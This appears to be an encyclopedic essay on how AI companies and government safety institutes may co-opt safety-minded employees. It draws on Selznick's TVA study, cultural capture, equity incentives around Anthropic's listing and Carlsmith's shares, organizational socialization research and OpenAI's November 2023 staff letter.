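# Co-optation of safety-minded insiders by the AI companies and agencies they join

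## What co-optation means and how to recognise it

Co-optation happens when an organization absorbs a critic or reformer in a way that weakens the criticism or the reform. Sociologists have studied it since the 1940s, at first in public agencies. It is now a concern in artificial intelligence because many of the people who most fear advanced AI work for the companies that build it or the government bodies that test it. Safety-minded insiders are those who took such jobs at least partly to reduce the dangers. They hope to change their employers, but the job may change their own views or behavior instead.

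Three companies come up repeatedly. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others started OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory in 2015. It added a profit-making arm in 2019 and released ChatGPT in 2022. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, with safety as its declared purpose. Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014 and merged it with its own Google Brain team in 2023 to form Google DeepMind. Britain and the United States each announced a government AI safety institute in November 2023 to study and test advanced models. Britain's is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

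AI companies pay their staff partly in equity, meaning shares or rights to shares in the company. Employees come to own this equity in instalments, usually over several years, which is called vesting. Private companies' shares aren't listed on a stock exchange, so staff mostly have to wait for an organized sale, called a tender offer, to turn them into cash. Government institutes are a useful comparison because they pay only salaries. If their staff drift towards the industry's view, shares in the employer can't be the reason.

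### The case for going in, and the case against

A researcher who thinks advanced AI could go catastrophically wrong may get an offer from one of these employers. The usual argument for accepting is that the companies will likely keep building whether or not she joins, and if she declines, the job will go to someone else, probably someone less worried. A commenter on Ellen's (2024) post, *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, made this argument and added that beliefs within an organization shift over time and tend to converge. If some staff keep arguing persuasively that the technology could kill everyone, their colleagues will come to believe it more than staff at a company where nobody makes that case. The commenter even thought an engineer on the product side might do more good than a member of the safety team, because she may see development work that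 the safety staff don't, and colleagues easily dismiss warnings from someone whose job is to warn.

A staff member of 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, defended the same conclusion in that debate, that for some people a job at a leading AI company, even outside safety work, can be the best next step. But in its own guidance, the charity urges enormous care before joining any organization that might turn out to be a huge force for harm.

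Ellen, who wants society to restrict the companies, thinks the work itself does damage. Techniques for inspecting and steering a model also make it a better product. Research into a dangerous capability can give colleagues the idea of building it. A visible safety team helps a company recruit idealists, lobby politicians and reassure customers. Managers can also move a researcher at any time onto work she never signed up for, and she must then comply or lose her job. Ellen replies that the point about the empty desk treats a whole community's decision as one person's. If the organizations that advise idealistic people stopped recommending these jobs, that refusal would itself be a public signal. These are an advocate's reasons, and Ellen doesn't estimate the size of the effects, so they can't settle whether the work does more harm than good.

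Most of this dispute would remain even if insiders' opinions never changed. But Ellen also argues that working long hours among colleagues on the same kind of pay makes it harder to keep one's perspective. If she is right, this undermines a basic assumption of the case for joining, that a person who gains influence in her fourth year still wants what she wanted when she signed. Influence tends to come late, while exposure to the company starts on the first day. Junior staff seldom see the most sensitive plans, let alone decide them, and an insider who means to sound the alarm can usually do it only once, so she has reason to wait for clearer evidence. The commenter's mechanism also works in both directions. If beliefs in a group converge, a worried minority may draw the majority towards its view or drift towards the majority's.

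### Selznick and the Tennessee Valley Authority

The idea of co-optation as a two-way bargain comes from *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), the American sociologist Philip Selznick's study of the Tennessee Valley Authority. Congress created the TVA in 1933 to build dams, sell electricity and improve farming in one of the poorest parts of the United States. This work made the agency powerful enemies, and it needed local allies. According to the encyclopedia entry *Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA)*, two of its three directors, David Lilienthal and Harcourt Morgan, decided that all the farm programmes (demonstration farms, erosion control, fertilizer) should cooperate with the region's land-grant colleges, the public colleges that taught and promoted agriculture. Harcourt Morgan, a former president of one such college, was to control those programmes. For five years he and Lilienthal outvoted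 the chairman, Arthur Morgan, a utopian reformer.

Selznick defined co-optation as bringing new elements into an organization's leadership or policy-making to ward off threats to its stability or existence. The colleges and their allied farm organizations had standing in every county and friends in Congress, and their support helped to shield the TVA and its electricity business. The TVA made policy concessions in return. Its farm programmes mostly served the better-off farmers who were already the colleges' clients. Its agricultural staff sided with the colleges against other federal agencies, including one that helped poor tenants. It also gave up an early policy, opposed by the agricultural staff, of keeping a wide belt of public land around its reservoirs.

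How much of this was a bargain for survival is debatable. Richard Colignon's *Power Plays*, a later reanalysis of the agency's history, gives more weight to New Deal conflicts and to domination, and the board's repeated two-to-one votes fit that reading fairly well.

Selznick also distinguished formal from informal co-optation. In formal co-optation, an organization shares the outward signs of authority, or its administrative work, but keeps control of the real decisions. A seat on an advisory committee is the standard example. In informal co-optation, the organization gives actual power to a group strong enough to threaten it, usually without announcing it. *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021), a later reading of Selznick, describes leaders who invite others to share power while trying to keep their own power entrenched.

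Comparison with the TVA suggests that when an AI company hires its critics, co-optation is more likely to be of the formal kind, in which they get a title and a team while others make the decisions. The land-grant colleges kept their own budgets, staff and allies in Congress after they joined forces with the TVA, and that is a large part of why they could influence it. A safety-minded insider mostly gives up her outside base and depends on the company for her salary, computing power and access to the models she wants to study. The main exception is a researcher whose skills are so scarce that her departure to a rival would hurt the company. She, or a group of such researchers, has bargaining power, and a company might adopt a real safety policy to keep them.

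### Regulatory capture and cultural capture

Co-optation overlaps with regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees rather than the public. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) uses a strict definition, under which the industry deliberately and repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Traditional theories attribute capture to material self-interest. A firm may bribe an official, but more often an official hopes for a well-paid job in the industry later, or the agency depends on the firms it supervises for funding.

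Kwak adds the idea of cultural capture, in which the industry gets the same favourable decisions through shared identity, status and social ties. Officials more readily adopt a position when it comes from people they see as their own kind, look up to, or know. He describes a 2010 visit by staff of a new American consumer-protection bureau to a large financial institution. An executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. That person worked for the agency that regulated the bank, and replied, "No, I'm one of you."

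Strictly speaking, only the government institutes could suffer regulatory capture, since an AI company's employee is supposed to serve the company. But Kwak's three channels could lead either an official or an employee to share the industry's outlook without anyone planning it.

### Four explanations for an insider who stops pushing

Suppose a researcher argued publicly, before joining an AI company in 2022, that nobody should train models beyond a certain capability level until better safeguards exist. By 2026 she no longer argues this. Her silence could have several quite different explanations, though an outsider may be quick to call her co-opted.

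She may have undergone conversion, in which incentives or surroundings, rather than evidence, change a person's beliefs or values. If so, she says the same things in private as in public, and she keeps saying them for some time after she leaves, particularly if she still holds shares. Her earlier writing would show that her views changed abruptly, and the change would follow events in her own life, such as a promotion or a large grant of shares, more closely than any discovery about AI. Her opinions would probably also have moved in the employer's favour on largely unrelated matters, such as government regulation, the motives of rival companies and how hard it is to make a model safe.

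Or she may be constrained, meaning that she believes exactly what she believed in 2022 but has reasons to keep quiet. A contract may forbid her to speak, she may fear losing access, or she may have judged that patient argument in meetings achieves more than a public quarrel. Her private and public statements then differ, and she should express the old view publicly again after she leaves, once the restrictions no longer bind her. Keeping quiet can also be a deliberate tactic, and its success is hard to see from outside, because a researcher who talked her managers out of a risky release leaves as little public trace as one who tried and failed.

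Selection can make a group look converted even when none of its members has changed their mind. If six people on a team of ten favour a pause, and four of them resign and are replaced by people who don't share their view, support for a pause drops from 60% to 20%. Detecting this requires following individuals instead of averages. It also requires finding out what people thought before they joined, since those who accept an offer probably had a better opinion of the company than those who turned it down. Kwak describes the same sorting among regulators. People with strong views about the environment seek work at the Environmental Protection Agency, whereas before the financial crisis hardly anyone became a bank regulator to protect consumers.

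The most charitable explanation is that the insider learned something, and changed her view because she met better evidence or arguments on the inside. She may have watched a safety method work on models that no outsider has used, or found practical problems with the pause she once proposed. A person who has learned something looks much like one who has been converted, since in both cases her private and public views agree and last after she leaves. Telling them apart means asking whether she can name what changed her mind, whether that evidence also persuades people with nothing at stake when the company publishes it, and whether working inside has ever moved her towards a view that was awkward for her employer. Someone who has grown calmer about one danger and more alarmed about another has probably been learning. If every revision suits the company, suspicion is reasonable, but it falls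 short of proof because the evidence may really have been reassuring.

These histories can mix. For example, constraint adds to selection, because the people who find silence hardest to bear are likely to be the first to resign. The histories also differ in how far they count as co-optation. Conversion clearly counts. Constraint counts when the silence harms the cause more than the private influence helps it, which an outsider can rarely judge. Selection may leave a company without reformers even if none of them became more compliant. Learning is not co-optation, even when the employer likes the result.

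### Why they are hard to tell apart

Nobody can observe how the same researcher would have turned out in the career she turned down. Comparing her with people who stayed outside doesn't solve this, because the two groups differed before anyone was hired and because AI changed so much in these years that outsiders revised their views too. Kwak had the same problem with regulators. He wrote in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013) that the hard part of his original paper was distinguishing cultural capture from ordinary ideology, in which officials act on their sincere views. Some readers liked the idea but asked how he could prove that cultural capture ever happens. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016) he conceded the point completely, because a regulatory decision always has more than enough causes to explain it. Psychologists can separate one motive from another in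 a laboratory, but he thought this unlikely to be practical for regulatory policy.

The best sign that insiders are constrained is what they say in private, but a friend who reports it breaks a confidence. Statements made after people leave are easier to get, but the sample is skewed, because someone who resigns in protest has more reason to speak than someone who leaves contentedly. A former employee's new employer and colleagues may also influence her.

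The word "co-optation" is also hard to apply because a critic who says that an insider's reform has weakened for bad reasons generally has to assume that the original view was right. Kwak, a critic of bank regulators, acknowledges this problem. While a Californian was suing Citibank over late fees on her credit card, a federal banking agency proposed a rule that classed such fees as interest, which freed the bank from California's law. Kwak grants that even this apparent favour can be defended, since sparing banks fifty different sets of state restrictions arguably makes credit cheaper. He also says that a disaster doesn't prove that the policy before it was bad, just as a failed gamble in American football doesn't prove that the team should have kicked. The public interest in AI is at least as unsettled. Informed people disagree about whether a pause would lower the danger or merely hand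 the lead to less careful developers, so there is no agreed starting point from which to measure an insider's drift.

The people around outsiders can shape their views too. Some critics say that environmental groups have captured the Environmental Protection Agency, and whether or not they are right, Kwak's three channels are not limited to industry. A researcher whose friends all think the AI companies are reckless may lose their approval if she softens her opinion. Her view before she joined may owe as much to those friends as her later view owes to her colleagues.

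Kwak takes this influence seriously even though it is hard to prove. Rules that guard only against bribery leave every other channel of influence open, and he thinks a society that accepts this should do so deliberately. He found it telling that the bank regulators' mistakes so often favoured the banks. Looking for a similar bias among AI insiders requires a record of what they believed before they joined. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left such a record when he published his reservations about Anthropic on moving there in 2025.

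## Company shares and the judgement of those who hold them

Carlsmith planned to accept shares in Anthropic along with his job, and a reader of his announcement soon asked him why. The reader thought that someone whose work may show that a model is dangerous shouldn't lose a fortune by showing it. Equity is the easiest pressure on insiders to measure, because shares have a price, and one of the few that an employer could remove by changing a contract.

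### From a share grant to a safety decision

A hypothetical researcher joined Anthropic in March 2025 with a $1 million grant of shares, vesting evenly over four years. Investors were then paying the equivalent of $5.61 a share, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* (2026), so she received about 178,000 shares. At first the grant mainly gave her a reason to stay, since she would forfeit any unvested shares if she left. Investors then paid $14.10 a share in September 2025, $25.91 in February 2026 and $58.90 in May, and when Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange that November it sold shares at $83. Her grant is now worth about $14.8 million, about two-fifths of it vested, and most of her wealth probably depends on one company.

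Her managers then ask her to help judge a new model. Some test results look bad, and it would take three months to find out whether they have an innocent explanation. If the delay cut the share price by 5%, she would lose about $740,000, while a release would cost her nothing unless something went wrong. Hers is only one of several opinions, so she can tell herself that it won't decide the matter. That excuse is weaker for people nearer the top of the company, who also hold far more shares. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders has 230 to 240 million shares, worth $19 billion to $20 billion at the listing price, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* (2026). The same 5% fall would cost each of them about $1 billion.

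The researcher could conclude that the model is dangerous and recommend its release anyway out of conscious self-interest, though the fear of exposure might stop her. It seems more likely that she would never reach that conclusion. She would check the alarming result more carefully than the reassuring one, find the innocent explanation convincing, and recommend release with a clear conscience. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. Penalties for dishonesty do little to prevent it, because she believes her own recommendation.

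### What staff at OpenAI and Anthropic hold

According to Anthropic (2026), investors bought 1.127 billion shares in its offering, which at $83 each comes to about $93.5 billion. That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting all the shares it may still have to issue. Mint put the combined holdings of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees, excluding the co-founders, at $232 billion, or nearly $44 million each. The average is misleading because early recruits hold far more than recent ones. Investors estimated that at least 400 people had $100 million or more. The average also includes unvested shares and doesn't subtract tax.

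Anthropic's staff can't sell their shares quickly. They could sell 10% on the day of the listing and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most must use a written plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many must wait 60 days between making a plan and selling. The rule is meant to prevent insider trading, but it also means that an evaluator who finds a serious problem can't sell her shares before the news gets out, so she loses money along with the other shareholders.

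OpenAI is still private, and its staff have depended on tender offers to sell their shares. In August 2026 the company itself bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees, at a valuation of $852 billion. This followed sales of $6.6 billion in October 2025 and $1.5 billion in 2024, according to *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. In November 2026 OpenAI reportedly received the first $11 billion of a new funding round. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), which relied on Bloomberg's unnamed sources, added that the company had postponed its listing.

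Some staff choose to keep their shares when they could sell. Anthropic held a tender offer in April 2026 at $25.91 a share. Protos listed Dario and Daniela Amodei among the sellers, but employees as a whole sold less than the $5 billion to $6 billion that investors had reportedly been willing to buy. 金融界 suggested that some expected a better price after the listing. They were right, since the shares more than tripled in seven months. An employee who turns down cash in the hope of a higher price is, in effect, making a new bet on the company's success.

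The listing may also make the money harder to forget. While a company is private, its staff learn a new share price every few months, when investors put in more money. Once it is listed, they can check the price at any time. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day and at $87.64 two trading days later, a fall of almost 10%.

### Experiments on bias and conflicts of interest

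*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997) describes experiments on unnoticed bias that Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein ran with colleagues. They gave pairs of students the same file of evidence from a real Texas lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. One student in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other played the driver, and the two tried to agree on a payment. Before bargaining, the students privately wrote down what settlement they thought was fair and guessed what a real judge had awarded after seeing the same file. A close guess earned a bonus, so the students had a reason to be accurate.

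Those who played the motorcyclist guessed $14,527 higher on average than those who played the driver, and their idea of a fair settlement was $17,709 higher. In another version of the experiment, some pairs learned their roles before reading the file and others only afterwards. Of the pairs who learned their roles first, 28% failed to reach a settlement, compared with 6% of the others. The students who already knew their side seem to have taken in the evidence differently as they read it.

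Babcock and Loewenstein also tried warning students about the bias. Those who read a description of it were just as biased as the others, although they came to expect it in their opponents. Making students list the weaknesses in their own case reduced the bias.

Auditors are a closer comparison, because a company pays them to say whether its accounts are sound. In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias*, Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman (2010) asked people to value a fictional company that was up for sale. Some played the buyer or the seller, and others played an auditor working for one of the two. The auditors gave one valuation in public and another in private, and the experimenters paid them if the private one was close to impartial experts' valuation. The private valuations still favoured the auditors' clients, even though this cost the auditors money, which suggests that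 they believed their own figures and were not only trying to please their clients.

Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore gave an early account of this research in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002). The sellers' auditors privately valued the company 30% higher on average than the buyers' auditors did. The article also described a test in which 139 professional auditors judged five ambiguous sets of accounts. Those who imagined that the company had hired them were on average 30% more likely to approve its accounts than those who imagined working for another firm.

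Moore, Philip Tetlock, Tanlu and Bazerman used findings like these to explain the American accounting scandals of the early 2000s in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006). Companies chose, paid and could dismiss their own auditors, often bought consulting services from the same firms, and later hired some of the individual auditors. The paper argues that auditors gave way on small points, one at a time, without noticing how far these pressures had moved them, and that few decided to be corrupt. It calls this process "moral seduction". The theory is based on psychological research and the history of one profession, and the paper doesn't test it on auditors at work.

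Much of this applies to AI staff. Evidence about a model's safety is often as ambiguous as the lawsuit file, and an employee knows which side she is on before she reads it. Her stake is also far larger than a student's. American rules forbid auditors from owning shares in the companies they audit, but safety evaluators at AI companies commonly own shares in the company whose models they test.

The students, however, had no reason to care about the motorcyclist, while many safety-minded insiders believe a bad mistake could kill them and their families. These insiders joined to find danger, and a researcher who catches a serious flaw may win more respect than one who reports that all is well. The experiments also lasted only an hour or so, whereas colleagues can challenge AI staff for years. So the 30% gap among the auditors is no guide to the size of the bias at an AI company, or even to whether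 it outweighs these other motives.

The auditors in these experiments held no shares, yet working for one side, or merely imagining it, was enough to shift their judgement. The results are good evidence that people fail to notice their own bias, but they don't show that taking away someone's shares would remove it.

### The argument over Carlsmith's shares

A reader raised much the same problem under Carlsmith's November 2025 announcement that he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of Claude, its AI model. Carlsmith had said that he would arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave, or see the company's shares lose their value. The reader objected that this fell short of a basic precaution. Someone in such a job may have to conclude that further training or deployment is unsafe, the reader argued, and should make sure beforehand that this conclusion wouldn't cost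 him huge sums. The reader would also have liked Carlsmith to sell the shares he already owned in other AI-related companies. But a conflict of interest over one's own employer seemed much worse to the reader, because an employee can do far more to affect its value.

An Anthropic employee who held equity disagreed that the shares had much effect on their judgement. The employee had never noticed the shares as a consideration when arguing inside the company for things that would cost it money, and thought that someone really driven by money would also have put more effort into avoiding tax. The employee readily admitted to other sources of bias, such as having a secure, high-status job, not wanting to hurt people's feelings, and enjoying being in the know. The employee also thought that choosing to live in Berkeley or San Francisco easily has ten times as much influence on a person's view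 of these questions as owning shares.

Another commenter replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, so never thinking about the money is poor evidence that it has no effect. Babcock and Loewenstein's findings support this reply, since even the students who knew about the bias didn't correct for it. The employee accepted that outsiders had every right to be sceptical, but remained fairly sure of their position.

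The employee's comparison may well be right, and it fits the auditors who owned nothing, but it doesn't answer the objection. If surroundings and shares both push a person towards her employer's view, the shares still add to the pressure, even if they add less. The two are also hard to separate, because an Anthropic employee works among several thousand colleagues whose wealth rises and falls with the same share price. Someone who refused shares would still feel some of the effect through colleagues who accepted them. This weakens the case for one person refusing shares, and strengthens the case for changing how a company pays whole teams.

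Carlsmith agreed with the objector that leaders and staff who influence the choice between safety and profit could lose a lot of money by choosing safety, and he didn't want this to lead him to make decisions that raised the risk of catastrophe. But the sum was too large for him to turn down casually. He could give some of it away, and it would also bring him security, the freedom to change careers or fund his own projects, and a way to help his family. He acknowledged that some of these reasons were selfish. He planned to accept the shares for now, keep thinking and talking to friends and colleagues, and give up the shares later if his role or the situation called for it.

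Waiting is sensible in that it would let him learn how much influence he really had, but by then he would have spent longer in the job and might have much more to lose. Anthropic's share price rose nearly sixfold between September 2025 and the listing, so anyone who put off this choice in late 2025 would now find it a good deal harder. Refusing the shares on the first day takes less willpower, because the money has never felt like one's own.

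He was also unsure what the general rule should be. A company could pay all its staff in cash, or only those who work on safety. If it withheld shares from safety staff and gave them nothing in exchange, they would earn much less than colleagues who make the models more powerful, and researchers who care about both safety and money might choose that work instead. Paying safety staff the same total in cash would avoid this.

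Other commenters debated whom an insider needs to convince. Someone without shares has more credibility with the public, which often suspects that companies talk about extinction to advertise their products. Inside the company, a shareholder may be more persuasive, because she can say that she will lose money along with her colleagues.

### Donation pledges and matching

Many Anthropic employees plan to give away a large part of their shares, and the company matches their donations. About half of the staff take part, Canelakes reported. Staff who joined before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares, and Anthropic gives three shares for each one, according to Mint. Later recruits can pledge up to a quarter, matched one for one. Protos calculated from the listing documents that Anthropic used about 28 million non-voting shares to cover a $2 billion match for donations made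 in August 2026.

In an invented example of a conflict of interest, three employees each hold vested shares worth $5 million, and the price falls by 10% before any of them sells.

| | Employee loses | Charities lose | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pledge | $500,000 | nothing | $500,000 |
| Early recruit pledges half, matched 3 to 1 | $250,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,250,000 |
| Later recruit pledges a quarter, matched 1 to 1 | $375,000 | $250,000 | $625,000 |

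The early recruit has pledged $2.5 million and the company adds $7.5 million, so her charities have $10 million that depends on the share price until they sell their shares. The pledge halves what she personally stands to lose, which clearly helps if the worry is greed. But she cares about the charities' shares as well as her own, and together they are worth two and a half times what she held before. If she gives to malaria prevention, she may think of a lower price as children who go without bed nets. This bias could be harder to notice than greed because it feels like conscience.

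The Anthropic employee in the exchange with Carlsmith's critics had pledged half of their shares to charity, and thought the pledge added almost nothing to their charitable reason to want Anthropic to succeed. Colleagues were going to give vastly larger sums to similar causes, so the employee already had about 99% of that reason without the pledge. This is a good argument that one person's pledge does little harm. It also implies that a safety-minded employee who shares those causes would keep nearly all of the charitable conflict of interest even if she refused every share.

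Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into a charitable fund of its own. Canelakes reported an estimate that these shares, the employees' pledges and the match were together worth about $156 billion when the shares traded at roughly $95. A few days later they were worth $12 billion less. The seven co-founders have separately said that they will give away 80% of their equity, but the company's listing documents describe those promises as voluntary and revocable.

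The charities will also have to wait to reduce their exposure. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reported that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. Someone in the discussion of Carlsmith's shares believed that many of those who had been able to sell earlier used the cash to buy more Anthropic shares through their stock options, because the tax rules made this a good way to have more to give later. If so, wanting to give more led them to increase their financial stake in the company.

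A pledge would do more for a safety-minded insider's independence if the recipient sold the shares as soon as it could, and if the company matched the gift with a fixed sum in cash. But donors who expect the share price to keep rising would see this as taking money from the poor, and the price has risen over the past two years.

### Shareholders who dissented, and pay in cash

Equity does not control its holders' opinions, since some of them speak against their employers' interests. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024 although he expected to lose his shares as a result. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, before his shares had vested, and warned that AI could kill everyone. Several employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also signed a public call in 2025 to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

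These cases rule out the crudest version of the theory. They are weak evidence about the average employee, because we hear about people who dissent but not about those who quietly talk themselves out of it. Signing a public statement is also a weaker test than it looks, because one more signature hardly makes a ban more likely and so puts very little of the signer's wealth at risk. It would be stronger evidence if shareholders who took part in release decisions were as cautious as equally well-informed colleagues without shares, but nobody has published such a comparison.

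Evidence that shares sway their holders' judgement is no clearer. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless Altman returned as chief executive. A pending sale of their shares may have influenced them, but loyalty to Altman would also explain the threat.

The leaders answer that commercial success makes it easier to be careful. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic "will not bend to either business or political pressure", and that its stronger finances would strengthen its resolve, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's 5,300 employees are worth over $50 million each after blockbuster IPO* (2026). He has a point, since a company with more than $90 billion of new money can survive a delay that might ruin a poorer one. But his promise covers only conscious choices, and Moore's auditors were swayed without noticing it. Anthropic took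 more care over the trust that can elect most of its directors. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company said it intends the trustees to be "financially disinterested".

Paying safety staff in cash would remove their stake in the share price, but they would still depend on the company. As Carlsmith pointed out, an employee may keep quiet to protect her salary. A salary gives her a reason to stay in favour with her managers whatever the share price does but, unlike shares, it gives her no reason to oppose a delay they want. Unvested shares are worse than either cash or vested shares, because she loses them if she leaves and they lose value if the company does badly.

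Vested shares that an employee can sell may even make her freer. A researcher with $10 million in the bank can resign tomorrow, while a colleague with a mortgage who lives on her salary may have to think about it for a year. But the shares give her this freedom only if she sells them and puts the money into something unconnected with AI, which means giving up any further rise in their price.

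## Socialization and loyalty to colleagues

An insider who sells all her shares still works with the same people every day. From them she learns which worries count as serious and which as naive, whom to consult before raising an objection, and how strongly she can put it. Sociologists call this organizational socialization. It happens in every workplace and is mostly harmless, since a newcomer who never picked up her colleagues' habits would get little done. But an insider who wants reforms could also learn from her colleagues to stop asking for them.

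### How organizations shape newcomers

The standard theory comes from the management scholars Van Maanen and Schein (1977), in *Toward a theory of organizational socialization*, published in final form in 1979. They described six choices that an employer makes, often without planning to, about how to bring in new people. They thought each choice makes a newcomer either readier to change her role or more inclined to do the job as her predecessors did. Epstein (1983), in *Socialization practices and their consequences*, explained their predictions roughly as follows.

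| | Encourages conformity | Leaves more room for change |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Formal: newcomers train apart from regular staff | Informal: they learn on the job, so the result depends on the outlook they find there |
| Company | Collective: newcomers train as a group | Individual: each learns alone, so the result depends on who teaches her |
| Steps | Sequential: known stages lead to the job she wants | Random: no clear path exists |
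| Timing | Variable: nobody knows when promotion will come | Fixed: everyone knows the timetable |
| Role models | Serial: experienced staff groom their successors | Disjunctive: she has nobody to copy |
| Identity | Divestiture: the employer tries to remake her | Investiture: the employer welcomes her as she is |

Epstein explained most of these effects through anxiety. A newcomer who knows exactly what people expect of her has little reason to experiment, and a very anxious one conforms to feel safe. Uncertainty about promotion also encourages conformity, because it gives power to whoever decides on promotions. New ideas come most easily to someone who is a little unsure of her role but fairly secure in her job.

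On this theory, a safety researcher at a young AI company might be quite willing to change her role, since she may have no predecessor to copy and the company may have hired her partly because she was worried about safety. But she could do that without being willing to oppose her employer. Schein had earlier distinguished rebels, who reject all of an organization's norms, from conformists, who accept all of them, and from "creative individualists", who accept only the norms that the organization can't do without. At a company that builds the most advanced models, the indispensable norm may be that it should go on building them. A creative individualist there could feel free to invent new safety tests and argue about release dates, yet never seriously ask whether the company should train the next model.

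Epstein tested the theory on the engineering group of a computer firm with a reputation for innovation. She interviewed 13 supervisors about how they brought in new engineers, and found six of the seven tactics she expected. The exception was promotion, which had no fixed timetable, although this didn't seem to stifle anyone. This is weak support, since the supervisors were describing their own intentions and she didn't interview the newcomers. The supervisors also looked for recruits who were already individualistic and creative, so selection may explain much of the group's character.

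In *Socialization tactics*, Ashforth and Saks surveyed business school graduates four months and ten months into new jobs. Graduates whose employers took a more structured approach to socializing new hires made less effort to change their roles, and changed them less. They also identified more with the organization, felt more committed to it, were less stressed and had less intention of quitting. An employer could easily see these results as successful management, and most of the graduates probably would too.

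In the newest large review, *New Horizons for Newcomer Organizational Socialization*, Bauer, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) combined results from 183 studies. They reported correlations, which run from -1 to 1, and counted those above 0.26 as large. Structured tactics for bringing in newcomers had correlations of 0.24 to 0.40 with four signs that a newcomer had settled in: acceptance by colleagues, a clear role, mastery of the work and a sense of fitting in. Having role models and feeling welcome as oneself had the highest correlations, at 0.29 to 0.47, and group training away from the job had the lowest, at 0.10 to 0.30. This suggests that colleagues help newcomers settle in more than induction courses do.

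Newcomers who felt accepted tended to be more satisfied (a correlation of 0.42) and more committed to the organization (0.40). But acceptance was only weakly correlated with leaving (-0.12), so it seems to affect how people feel about an employer far more than whether they stay.

Bauer and colleagues didn't analyse readiness to challenge the employer, so none of these figures measures it. Researchers also now count fixed timetables and a warm welcome as structured tactics, although the original theory expected both to encourage change. Correlations can't show which came first, since people who like their employer may remember their welcome more fondly. Even a real rise in commitment wouldn't amount to conversion, because someone can be devoted to a company and still think its plans are dangerous.

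### When criticism of the company feels personal

Social identity theory, which the psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed in the 1970s, offers a reason why commitment to an organization might affect judgement. People base part of their identity on the groups they belong to, and want to think well of those groups. In Tajfel's early experiments, schoolboys who believed they had been grouped by which of two painters they preferred gave more money to members of their own group than to the others, although they gained nothing themselves. Employees have much stronger ties than these boys had. One widely used questionnaire measures identification with an organization partly by asking whether criticism of it feels like a personal insult.

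Suppose an outside critic calls a company's safety testing reckless. A researcher there is friends with the man who ran the tests, and remembers him staying until midnight to repeat one that looked odd. She has relevant information that the critic lacks, and may be right to think the charge unfair. But agreeing with the critic would mean thinking badly of her friend, and perhaps of herself for helping him. She would find it hard to tell how much of her disagreement came from the evidence and how much from affection.

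Several features of AI companies could strengthen such ties, including the long hours Ellen mentioned and the reluctance to hurt people's feelings that the Anthropic employee admitted to. Some of the friendships are older than the companies' present rivalries and extend to the people who fund or advise them. When the charity Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that its director, Holden Karnofsky, shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. A dispute over safety policy can therefore also be a dispute among housemates or relatives, though such ties don't prove that anyone's judgement suffered.

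Colleagues who share an insider's worries can have a similar effect. An engineer at an oil company may expect criticism from environmentalists and discount it as coming from the other side, but an insider at a safety-minded AI company works with people who have read the same warnings and worry about the same dangers as she does. If they have looked at a plan and accepted it, she may reasonably take their agreement as evidence that it is sound. That evidence is weaker than it looks if each of them was reassured by the others.

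Talk of a mission makes it even harder to separate the cause from the employer. A person who joined to protect humanity may come to feel that whatever harms the company harms humanity too. At OpenAI the mission and the company's interests were separate, at least formally, because the non-profit's directors had a duty to its mission and not to the company's investors or staff.

### OpenAI's staff letter of November 2023

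The directors used that power on Friday 17 November 2023, when they dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. They said he had not been consistently candid with them, but gave almost no details. They also removed his co-founder Greg Brockman from the board, and Brockman then quit. Over the weekend investors tried to bring Altman back, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, offered to hire him and any staff who wanted to follow.

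On Monday employees published a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. By the next day at least 725 of about 770 had signed, according to Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023). They accused the directors of incompetence and, as The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported, of having "undermined our mission and company". They also complained that the directors had told managers that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Many employees evidently saw this remark as proof that the directors were unfit to run the company, though the directors may have been stating their duty.

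One of the signers was Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had helped to dismiss Altman three days earlier and was still a director. The Irish Times reported that staff had put increasing pressure on him over the weekend to change sides. He apologised publicly and wrote that he had never intended to harm OpenAI. He probably learned nothing in those three days that cleared Altman of the board's charge. But he did learn that the company might collapse, which was a good reason to reverse the decision even if his opinion of Altman hadn't changed. His reversal therefore looks more like constraint, or a new estimate of the consequences, than conversion. By 22 November Altman had an agreement to return, and most of the directors who had dismissed him, including Sutskever, lost their seats.

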